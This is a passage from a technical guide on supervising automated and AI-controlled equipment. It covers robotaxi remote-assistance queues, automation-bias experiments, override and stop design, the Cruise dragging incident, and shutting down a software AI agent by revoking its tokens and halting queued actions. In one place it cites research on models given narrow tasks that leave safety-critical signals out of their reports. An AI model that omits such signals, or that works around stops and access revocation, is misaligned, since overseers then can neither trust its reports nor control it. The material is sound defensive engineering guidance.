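The delays affected people outside the cars. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to the city's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). The Voice of San Francisco reports that staff at the city's emergency dispatch centre called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was a second queue, and it filled up for the same reason as the first. From July 2026, a state law requires companies to connect first responders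 to a person within 30 seconds (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The design of the cars also played a part. Requiring a car to wait for a person is cautious for one car at one junction, but when the power failure made hundreds of cars wait at once, there were not enough operators to help them.

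### Vehicles per remote operator

Waymo (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If all 829 cars from the power cut had made a request at the same moment, and each request had taken two minutes, 70 agents working on nothing else would have needed about 24 minutes to handle them all. The two minutes is an assumption, and Waymo may have had a different number of agents during the power cut in December.

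The ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 vehicles does not prove that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, although a comment published by Human Progress, a website about technological and social progress, treats it as proof. If each request takes two minutes, 70 agents can answer 2,100 an hour, enough for each vehicle to ask for help every 86 minutes. Nobody outside the companies has the number of requests, which would show how often the cars need help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say.

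The same Human Progress comment says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed that requirement. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. A fixed ratio would be easy to enforce, but the right number of operators depends on how many vehicles can request help at once, how long each request takes to handle, and how long a vehicle can safely wait.

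San Francisco's supervisors also asked whether agents in the Philippines could handle an emergency in the city. According to Waymo's figures in the senator's report, the one-way transmission delay is 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States. That difference could matter if Waymo's agents steered the cars, but they do not, and it is negligible compared with a wait of minutes in a queue.

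### Planning for the peak

For a simultaneous call, a simple formula gives the number of operators:

operators needed = systems that call at once × minutes per request / longest safe wait in minutes.

If the 100 systems can safely wait 10 minutes, including the time to handle each request, the owner needs 100 × 2 / 10 = 20 operators, although only 3.3 are busy on average. The owner can provide 20 operators or change the number of systems, the handling time, or the safe wait.

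**Reserve staff.** Extra operators are expensive because someone has to fill each position day and night. Remote specialists at the driverless-truck company Aurora work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). They average 42 hours a week, so filling one position for all 168 hours takes four people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Going from 6 to 20 positions would take 56 more employees, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

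On-call operators cost less but arrive late. If the additional 14 operators start after 15 minutes, the first six have cleared 45 requests by then, and all 20 need another 5.5 minutes to clear the remaining 55. The queue lasts about 20 minutes instead of 33, but 20 minutes is still twice the safe wait. KQED reports that Waymo told the hearing it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added.

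An early warning helps the owner call in extra staff in time. In the example, about eight requests normally arrive in five minutes. An alert set at 25 would sound almost immediately in a real surge and, if requests are independent, by chance only about once in four years. In December, Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge. It has since introduced alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals.

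**Fewer requests and alarms.** Waymo can now tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so they don't have to send a request at each dark signal, according to its product director (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If this removed 90% of the requests in the example, six operators could answer the remaining ten in about 4 minutes. But one wrong message then affects the whole fleet. For instance, if the signals in part of the region still work, the cars must not treat those signals as dark.

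In a control room, automatic suppression serves the same purpose. When the separator trips, its inlet closes, and alarms for low inflow and low level soon follow. Because the trip causes these alarms, the alarm system can hide them for ten minutes and show only the trip. Reising and Montgomery conclude that plants need alarm logic like this, which changes with the state of the process, to meet the limit for upsets.

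Suppression can hide a real fault. A low level after a trip is normal, but it could also mean that liquid is leaking from the vessel. Engineers have to decide for each alarm whether suppression is safe, then test the logic for each state of the plant, which takes a lot of work. Alarms that count as a layer of protection should be suppressed only in states where the hazard they guard against cannot arise.

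**Systems that can wait safely.** Doubling the safe wait halves the number of operators needed. At Aurora, a truck that gets no answer is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A vehicle parked off the road can wait an hour, so under the formula four operators would be enough for 100 vehicles, and the ordinary workload would then set the minimum.

The place where the system waits has to be safe for other people too, unlike the junctions where robotaxis stopped in San Francisco. The owner should also check how many systems can wait at the same time, because 50 trucks on the hard shoulder may leave no room for the next one. Closing the inlet on the separator gives the operator plenty of time but loses production. A crane with a load in the air may have no safe way to wait.

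**A cap on the number of systems supervised.** If none of this is possible, six operators with a safe wait of 10 minutes can supervise 6 × 10 / 2 = 30 systems. The owner then loses most of the saving that made remote supervision attractive. Raising the cap on the assumption that operators will work faster in an emergency is risky, because a hasty answer can be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. The report does not link that error to workload, but the case shows that the car may follow a wrong answer.

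The cap can be very low when each response takes a long time. Suppose one operator supervises several separators like the one in the earlier invented example, where the average response took about 7 minutes and the operator had 13. A brief power failure then causes all their outlet valves to close slowly. Two responses in a row take 14 minutes on average, so the owner can count on the operator for only one separator. The others need a device that closes the inlet automatically, even if one operator can easily handle all of them the rest of the year.

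## Designing displays and training so that operators notice AI errors

An operator who supervises one separator, with few alarms and 13 minutes to respond, can still fail to notice that the AI is wrong. Human-factors research describes four causes: operators pay less attention when little is happening, they accept automated results, they lose track of the situation, and their skills fade.

### Four ways supervision fails

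If the separator's AI loses control once a year and five operators share the shifts, each operator sees one such failure every five years on average, after 8,760 hours of watching the AI work. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) cites a paradox identified by Hancock, in which supervising an autonomous system can be so monotonous that operators become less vigilant, yet a crisis requires them to respond quickly and skilfully.

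Automation bias can affect even an attentive operator. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the automation did not flag. An operator makes an error of commission by leaving the inlet open because the separator's AI wrongly attributes a high level to a faulty sensor, and an error of omission by not checking the level when the AI reports nothing. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes AI models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. A user who trusts such a model is unlikely to find the missing signal.

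Situation awareness means knowing what state the equipment is in and where it is heading. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes an "automation conundrum" in which people give more reliable automation less attention and become less able to take over. It cites a finding that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. That is ten times the average takeover time given earlier, probably because drivers can brake long before they understand the situation.

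Skills also fade without use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, so the operator keeps the hardest tasks. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine control, but automation has removed the routine work that maintained this skill. Operators therefore need more training as automation increases, even though they intervene less often.

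### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Much of the controlled evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors wrong AI advice about cases with known answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, showing them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

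| Experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong. Part of the difference comes from losing a correct hint, because the comparison is not with radiologists working alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying these figures to practice, since the AI was simulated and wrong in 30% of the 40 cases. A real AI would probably be wrong less often, giving its users less reason to be suspicious.

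A newer mammography study suggests that people also look less carefully when the AI reports nothing. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, and readers spent less time on these cases. If operators behave the same way, they may not look at a correct level reading even when it is on the screen.

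Operators trained in AI can still miss its errors. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

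Wrong AI advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI.

Other studies have found less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did a task from their own job, the effect was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's suggestions. That may explain some of the results, but not those of the mammography study, where radiologists still followed wrong suggestions.

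### A simulated control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a simulated formaldehyde plant to test how well different kinds of support help operators respond to alarms. They recruited 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. Each participant was in one of four groups and faced three faults. In the hardest, they had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. The AI detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and displayed a shortened procedure for the situation. The table shows the success rates from one of the study's two statistical models.

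| Support | Easy fault | Medium fault | Hard fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures only | 99% | 69% | 22% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 99% | 87% | 52% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 99% | 86% | 36% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures, AI | 98% | 91% | 31% |

With the AI, participants reacted and recovered faster in the easy and medium cases. In the hard case, the AI seems to have done worse than paper procedures, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 21 to 23 people and the second statistical model gives the AI group the highest success rate, 45%, compared with 38% for prioritised alarms with paper procedures. The evidence that prioritising alarms helped in the hard case is stronger, because error rates differed significantly between the first two groups.

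Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict from the control system's records which participants would fail. The best predictors were the number of alarms and the type of fault. Reaction time, measured as the time until the participant switched the relevant control between automatic and manual, did not help predict failure. An owner who judges operators by how quickly they first respond may therefore learn little about whether they will solve the problem.

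The better model caught 78% of the failures, and 84% of its failure predictions were correct. Most failures happened in the hard case, however. At the success rates in the table, predicting that everyone will fail in the hard case would also catch about 78% of failures, with about 65% of the predictions correct. The alarm count also covers the whole exercise, including alarms caused by the participant's own mistakes, so it is partly a result of failure. The study therefore does not show how early the model could warn a supervisor.

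Equinor also tested an AI control room assistant with its own operators in a simulator. Jan Tore Ludvigsen, Equinor's head of organisational safety and human factors, says that the assistant's decisions were not reliable enough and that the company ended the project (*AI on human terms*, Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority [Havtil]).

### Detection rates after routine use of AI

The clearest evidence that skills may fade comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights adenomas. According to The Decoder, 19 experienced doctors performed the 1,443 examinations.

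The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point drop. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study covered only one AI system and was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. Scimex notes that the researchers stress the limits of the design. Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost skill or merely become less attentive without the AI's prompts, which would need different remedies.

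Numerous trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas while using AI, so the result does not mean that patients were worse off overall. A hospital could accept some loss of unaided skill if the AI were nearly always available, but the separator's operator needs that skill when the AI has failed.

### What to put on the display

A display can help the operator notice an AI error in several ways. These are invented examples for the separator:

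| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Show how reliable the result is | A light turns amber when the AI's predicted level disagrees with the mass balance |
| Show independent measurements | The reading from the second level sensor appears beside the one the AI uses |
| Ask for the operator's judgement first | The operator selects a likely cause before the AI's diagnosis appears |
| Explain the result | The AI lists the readings that led to its diagnosis |

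A trial of 72 AI-trained physicians supports showing operators how reliable the AI is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the benchmark figure separately from the case-by-case signals, so the improvement may not have come from the traffic light.

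Three other language models set the traffic light. They may have detected planted errors more easily than they would detect the AI's own errors, because strong models share many of their errors, as Hossain and colleagues found. A green light on a wrong result could increase the user's trust in it. On the separator, it therefore makes sense to base the light on the mass balance, which works differently from the AI.

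Displays should make independent measurements easy to compare, although the evidence for this is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many operators will not compare the two level readings if they have to open two screens and convert units. The readings should therefore appear side by side on the same scale, as should the outlet valve's commanded and measured positions. Plotting the AI's one-minute forecast and the actual level on a single chart would also make a growing gap between them easy to see.

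Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the general public gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and the measured rate of automation bias was only 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The task differed from reading mammograms, so the order of the answers may not explain the low rates.

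Recording the first answer also makes automation bias easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes counting how often a wrong AI result overturns a correct first judgement. Because answering first takes time, the separator's operator might use this method for maintenance advice or for diagnosis after the inlet has closed. The 6-minute failure is too fast for it, and even in the 20-minute failure the operator should be able to close the inlet without first answering a question.

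Explanations are the least dependable of the four measures. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make checking the AI's answer easier than solving the task alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a language model's answer first and its reasoning later. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers, but the estimates are very imprecise, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

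The AI's explanation should point to measurements that the operator can see on the same display. The operator can check "the second sensor reads 75%" at a glance, whereas a well-written paragraph about why the AI discounted the sensor may be convincing even if it is wrong.

### Practice on AI failures

Training should come after these design changes, not replace them. Johnsen and Park use the hierarchy of controls, a ranking of safety measures by effectiveness, which puts removing the hazard first and alarms and displays above procedures and training. The trial of the 44 physicians also suggests that a general course is not enough, because planted errors still misled physicians who had taken one. The trial did not compare them with untrained physicians, so the course may have helped somewhat.

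Operators therefore need to practise with the AI's actual failures. On the separator, exercises could include a stuck level sensor, a wrong valve command and a jammed valve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early experience with a system strongly affects later behaviour, so the AI should fail in some of the first sessions. New operators who see only correct results at first would start out as the radiologists in the mammography experiment did.

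Some exercises should also contain an unusual but correct command, such as briefly closing the outlet to protect equipment downstream, because operators may otherwise learn to reject everything unusual. Saghafian and colleagues cite research in which skilled operators monitoring ships remotely were better at delaying unnecessary interventions. Trainers should therefore record both the share of AI errors that operators catch and the share of correct results that they reject.

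### Manual operation at set intervals

The Decoder reports that experts who commented on the colonoscopy study called for regular practice without AI. The study does not show how often this practice is needed. An owner could start by giving each operator a one-hour session of manual control each month. Over five years, each operator would have 60 sessions, compared with the one takeover expected from real failures.

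Sessions on the real separator should be run at moderate, steady inflow, with the trip in service and a second person watching the level. Operators should practice handling fast failures in a simulator. To check whether sessions are frequent enough, trainers can measure how long each operator takes to bring the simulated level from 65% back to 50%, and how far the level overshoots. If the results get worse between sessions, the sessions are too far apart.

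### Planted errors as a measure of vigilance

Operators may perform well in an exercise because they expect the AI to fail, so planting mistakes in its output during normal work gives a more realistic measure of how often they notice errors. Suppose a separator's AI writes maintenance advice, and a supervisor secretly adds 20 wrong recommendations over three months. If the operators catch 16, their measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. That interval is too wide to judge one operator, but the test can reveal a large change in the whole team's catch rate.

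The supervisor could investigate whenever the team catches 12 or fewer of the 20 errors in a three-month period. If the true catch rate is still 80%, this happens by chance in about 3% of periods. If the catch rate has fallen to 60%, the rule triggers an investigation 58% of the time, and at 40%, 98% of the time.

Dividing the override rate by the catch rate estimates the AI's error rate, which also solves the earlier problem of interpreting a falling override rate. This works only if planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones.

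An error planted to test operators must never reach the equipment. The supervisor needs a list of all planted errors, and if an operator accepts one, the supervisor must withdraw it before anyone acts on it. False valve commands and alarms should be used only in a simulator, because an operator who suspects that a real alarm is a test may respond too slowly.

Operators should know that the owner plants errors, but not when. If they are punished for missing an error, they may reject correct results to protect themselves. Johnsen and Park recommend the "just culture" of European aviation, which does not punish people for mistakes in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence.

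### The dispute over human oversight

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a safeguard that every legal regime relies on, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight is useful because people can understand situations that were missing from the AI's training data and can sometimes deal with failures that no designer foresaw. For example, one Lion Air crew landed safely after switching off the 737 MAX's electric stabilizer control.

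Ludvigsen supports the EU requirement, but he objects when technology companies claim that their products are suitable for safety-critical work as long as a person monitors them. This moves the responsibility to the user, even though people get bored and trust systems too much. Saghafian and colleagues similarly argue that operators remain responsible for the consequences even though they are less involved in the work and understand less of what the system does.

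*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged pretrial criminal cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate. In some conditions it increased racial disparities, with people adopting the algorithm's pattern when they were supposed to correct it.

Supporters of oversight can reply that these are failures of design. Saghafian and colleagues say that effective oversight requires operators who know the system's limits, can detect problems, avoid over-reliance and can stop or change what the system does. Putting a person in front of a screen is not enough to meet these requirements. Johnsen and Park prefer the term "meaningful human control", which they define as the ability of people, technology and organisation together to keep a system under human control, within the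 limits of human ability. That definition places more of the burden on designers and employers, but adopting it does not improve people's ability to monitor.

An operator who responds to an independent alarm with a simple, practised action can plausibly fail in only one demand out of ten, the figure that HSE typically accepts. Judging whether an AI's result is correct is a different task, and very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment failed at it in more than half of the cases in which the AI was wrong. Physicians in the traffic-light trial did 7.6 points better with a better display, but that improvement would not close a gap of this size. An owner should therefore not claim a factor of 10 for an operator who checks an AI's results unless tests on realistic errors support it.

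Most of these experiments also tested people who had to consider every case. Plant operators instead watch for exceptions over months, and there is much less evidence about how often they notice AI errors. A supplier who names the operator as a safeguard should therefore state what the operator will see, how much time is available and what catch rate the safety case assumes, so that the owner can test that assumption. Experiments can show whether the operator had a realistic chance of preventing an accident, but they cannot settle who should be legally liable.

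Ludvigsen would keep machine learning out of control systems until companies can document that it is reliable and that people can retain control. This seems too strict for the separator, because the trip protects the vessel even if the operator notices nothing. It is reasonable for a crane that relies on cameras and has no independent way to detect a person under the load.

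## Designing the stop, the override and the return to manual control

An operator who notices that the separator's AI is wrong can respond in several ways, from ignoring one valve command to shutting the vessel down. The designer has to decide in advance who may use each intervention and how to reverse it. The values in this table are invented.

| Intervention | Who may use it | Time to take effect | State it leaves | How to reverse it |
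|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one result | Monitor, operator | 1 second | The valve keeps its last accepted position | The next accepted command replaces it |
| Correct one result | Operator | 10 seconds | The operator's value applies for five minutes | The AI resumes by itself |
| Restrict the AI | Operator, shift supervisor | 10 seconds | The AI works only at inflows below 30 m³/h | The shift supervisor lifts the limit |
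| Switch to the fallback controller | Monitor, operator | 5 seconds | The level stays under automatic control | The operator switches back once the level has stayed below 55% for ten minutes |
| Take manual control | Operator | 5 seconds | The valve stays where the operator puts it | The operator hands the valve to the fallback controller |
| Shut the equipment down | Trip, anyone in the control room | Up to 3 minutes | The inlet is closed and production stops | A formal restart |

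The mildest intervention is not always the best. If the AI sends the same wrong command every second, rejecting one command does not help, so the system could switch to the fallback controller after three rejections in a row. Manual control needs constant attention because the trip is the only function that still acts automatically. An operator who does not know what is wrong should close the inlet.

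The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between overriding a result and stopping the system. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide from the Spanish AI supervisor, reprints the relevant article. People who oversee a high-risk AI system must, as far as appropriate and proportionate, be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The guide gives no advice on building such a stop beyond referring readers to AESIA's advice on governance. One of its examples, a smart insulin pump, shows why more is needed, because switching the pump off prevents an overdose but also cuts off insulin that the patient needs.

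### Stopping the AI and making the equipment safe

Suppose the separator receives 37.2 cubic metres of liquid an hour, and its outlet valve lets out 0.6 cubic metres an hour for each percentage point it is open. The level then stays steady with the valve 62% open. If the AI wrongly closes the valve to 10% and the operator only stops the AI's program, the valve stays at 10% and the level keeps rising by 5.2 percentage points a minute. Closing the inlet would make the vessel safe even with the AI still running.

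An aircraft has no equivalent of closing the inlet, because switching off the autopilot leaves it in the air, where it may be hours from a runway. US Airways Flight 1549 lost all engine power after hitting a flock of birds. According to Johnsen and Park, the pilots took two minutes to decide what to do, and they had to keep flying the aircraft until they ditched it in the Hudson River.

When someone stops an AI that adjusts a ventilator's pressure and rate, the ventilator has to continue with fixed settings that a clinician has approved, because a patient receiving 14 breaths a minute needs a breath about every four seconds. Staff also need a hand-operated bag beside the bed in case the whole machine fails.

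On ships, a shutdown that protects an engine can endanger everyone on board. Johnsen and Park describe incidents on the supply ship Sjøborg and the cruise ship Viking Sky in which the crews did not understand or resolve a series of alarms, and the ships lost power or propulsion in a critical situation. Equipment like this needs a reduced mode of operation instead of a stop, and the designer has to state how long the equipment can safely stay in that mode.

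### The minimal-risk condition in automated driving

In automated driving, a minimal-risk condition is a stable, stopped state that a car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name. For example, a stopped car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind.

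The term "minimal risk manoeuvre" may be replaced. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A draft amendment from May, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, changes the term in one table to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate because it implies only that the risk is reduced, not that it is minimal.

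The robotaxi company Cruise had five levels of response to faults in its cars, according to a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) published the analysis together with an investigation by a law firm it had hired. With a minor fault, the car kept working until the end of its shift. At the next level, it finished its trip under tighter limits. More serious faults made it pull over, or slow down gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

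A separate subsystem chose how the car responded to a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car either stayed where it was or pulled over out of traffic, depending on what it had hit, where it was struck and how severe the impact seemed.

### The Cruise collision, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. These times count from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

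- 0 seconds: The car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its software classifies the impact as a side collision.
- 1.78 seconds: The car comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath.
- 1.83 seconds: It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 miles per hour.
- Within 5 seconds: Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving.
- 5.8 seconds: Unequal wheel readings, caused by the pedestrian's body resisting the movement, make the car begin another stop.
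- 8.8 seconds: The car stops for good, about 20 feet beyond its first stop.

Exponent attributes the second movement mainly to the software wrongly classifying the impact as a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to end, but the software did not accept the position because the edge of that lane was labelled wrongly on the map. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

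Koopman notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure. A monitor that checked only for such failures would therefore have missed the danger. The safe response depended on the software interpreting the collision correctly, and it did not.

Remote staff had no chance to prevent the dragging, because the car waited only 0.05 seconds before moving again. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. He also says it should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be under the car.

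A robotaxi that stops and waits can block traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for doing this may have influenced Cruise's design. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, says robotaxi delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Blocking a lane for 20 minutes is clearly better than moving a car that may have a person under it, but it is harder to justify when the car is only unsure about a traffic light.

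Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the defect in time. Cruise estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and the company had driven just over five million. By the 3/p rule, Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the highest rate in that range, one per 10 million miles.

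### What a stop needs in order to work

The operator's command has to reach the valve without passing through the AI. A stop button that works by signalling the AI's program is useless if the program has frozen. On the separator, a selector switch between the AI and the outlet valve could disconnect the AI's commands and connect the operator's. The inlet valve should have separate wiring and logic, so that the same failure cannot disable both valves.

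The person who sees the danger should be able to stop the equipment without asking anyone. If the operator has to make a 5-minute call to a manager before closing the inlet, 8 of the 13 minutes remain in the slow failure. With the response times assumed earlier, late responses rise from about 10% to 31%. GSMinfo reports that during the San Francisco power cut, the mayor could not reach Waymo at first, and the company suspended its service after he wrote to its co-chief executive.

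Giving operators this authority will cause some unnecessary shutdowns. If a shutdown costs €50,000 and a wrecked compressor costs €5 million, as stated earlier, stopping is cheaper whenever the chance of overfilling exceeds about 1%. The owner should therefore expect most precautionary stops to be unnecessary, and should not punish operators for them.

The operator also needs confirmation that the command has worked. *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations in the Petroleum Sector* (Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an operator's command always produce the same immediate, safe response. The review covers only nine papers and found little empirical evidence for specific design measures, but the principle is sensible. On the separator, the level keeps rising for 3 minutes after the operator starts closing the inlet, so the command could appear to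 have failed. The display should therefore acknowledge the command immediately, then show the valve's measured position and the falling inflow.

The designer also has to define what happens when a connection fails. The separator's AI could send a signal every second, and the fallback controller could take over after three missed signals. A spring can close the trip's inlet valve if power fails. The outlet valve has no equally safe position, because the vessel can overfill if the valve closes and gas can enter the liquid line if it stays wide open. The system could instead hold the outlet valve in position and sound an alarm, with the inlet trip still there to protect the vessel.

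A request that nobody answers, as happened in the power cut, is also a loss of communication. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings says federal regulators should ensure robotaxi companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The cars also need a rule for what to do if no answer arrives within a set time.

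A stop control that is easy to use can also be triggered by accident or by an attacker. A hinged cover can prevent accidental presses. Stop commands sent over a network need authentication, because an attacker who could send them might stop a plant or strand a whole fleet. The button in the control room should work without a password, which would delay the operator in an emergency, and access to the room should be restricted instead. A ventilator should not accept any remote command to stop ventilating the patient, even an authenticated one.

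In some designs, the operator can't override the automation once the equipment passes a limit. Saghafian and colleagues describe a system that allows manual intervention while the equipment is within its safety limits, but acts without waiting for the operator once the equipment is too far outside them. Similarly, the separator's trip prevents the operator from keeping the inlet valve open above 85%. Designers should prevent the operator from overriding an automatic action only if that action is safe even when triggered by mistake. The separator's trip meets this condition because closing the inlet is safe even if the trip's sensor is wrong. The 737 MAX's automatic system did not meet it, because the system could act on a faulty sensor and its action was itself dangerous.

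### Bumpless transfer

Suppose the AI holds the separator's level at 49% with the outlet valve 62% open, while the standby controller's output is 40%. If the operator switches to the standby controller, the valve closes from 62% to 40% and the level starts rising by 2.2 points a minute, an upset caused by the handover itself. Bumpless transfer avoids this by starting the standby controller from the valve's current position.

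The two values can drift apart because many conventional controllers add up past errors. Let the standby controller use

valve opening = S + 2 × (level − 50),

where S changes every minute by 0.2 × (level − 50). While the AI keeps the level 1 point below the standby controller's target of 50%, S falls by 0.2 a minute. The standby controller is not connected to the valve, so it cannot correct the error and S continues to fall. After 110 minutes, its output has dropped from 62% to 40%.

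After a switch at 40%, this controller would take about 8 minutes to stop the rise, and the level would peak at about 56%. With a manual setting of 40%, nothing would correct the valve automatically, so the level would reach the 60% alarm after 5 minutes and the trip limit after about 16.

To prevent this, the standby controller should continually recalculate S from the valve's measured position:

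S = 62 − 2 × (49 − 50) = 64.

Its output is then 64 − 2 = 62%, so the valve does not move at the handover. The operator's manual setting should follow the measured position in the same way. Following the AI's command instead could cause a jump if the valve has jammed at a different position.

A smooth start is unsafe when the valve is already in a dangerous position. In the fast failure, the AI has shut the outlet valve while the inflow is at its maximum of 50 cubic metres an hour. If the standby controller takes over when the level is at 70% and starts smoothly from the closed valve, the level passes the trip limit after about two and a half minutes. The emergency fallback should instead open the valve quickly to a preset position, such as 90%, and then control the level from there. The designer therefore needs separate rules for routine and emergency handovers.

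Returning control to the AI can also cause a jump. If the AI uses recent history to choose its next command, it needs the actual valve positions from while it was disconnected. Saghafian and colleagues recommend saving the point at which an operator left normal operation, to make returning easier. On the separator, the saved 62% is useful for comparison, but the system should not restore it automatically because the inflow may have changed.

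### Stopping an AI that acts through software

Suppose the separator's owner also has an AI agent that orders spare parts, changes maintenance schedules and emails suppliers. To stop it, administrators have to do more than close its program:

1. Revoke its access. They cancel its passwords and access tokens in every system it uses. Otherwise, an automatic restart could bring the agent back with the same access. Some tokens stay valid for an hour or longer unless someone cancels them separately.
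2. Halt queued actions. Unsent emails, scheduled jobs and tasks passed to other agents may still go ahead after the agent has stopped.
3. Save the log and end the program. The log shows which actions the agent completed and which it left unfinished.
4. Undo completed actions where possible, usually starting with the latest.

An administrator can change a maintenance date back. Restoring the whole schedule from a backup is riskier, because it also removes changes people have made since the backup. A supplier may agree to cancel an order but charge a fee. Nobody can recover deleted data if no copy exists, or make the recipient of a confidential email forget it. If a technician has already removed a sensor on the agent's instructions, someone has to go back and reinstall it.

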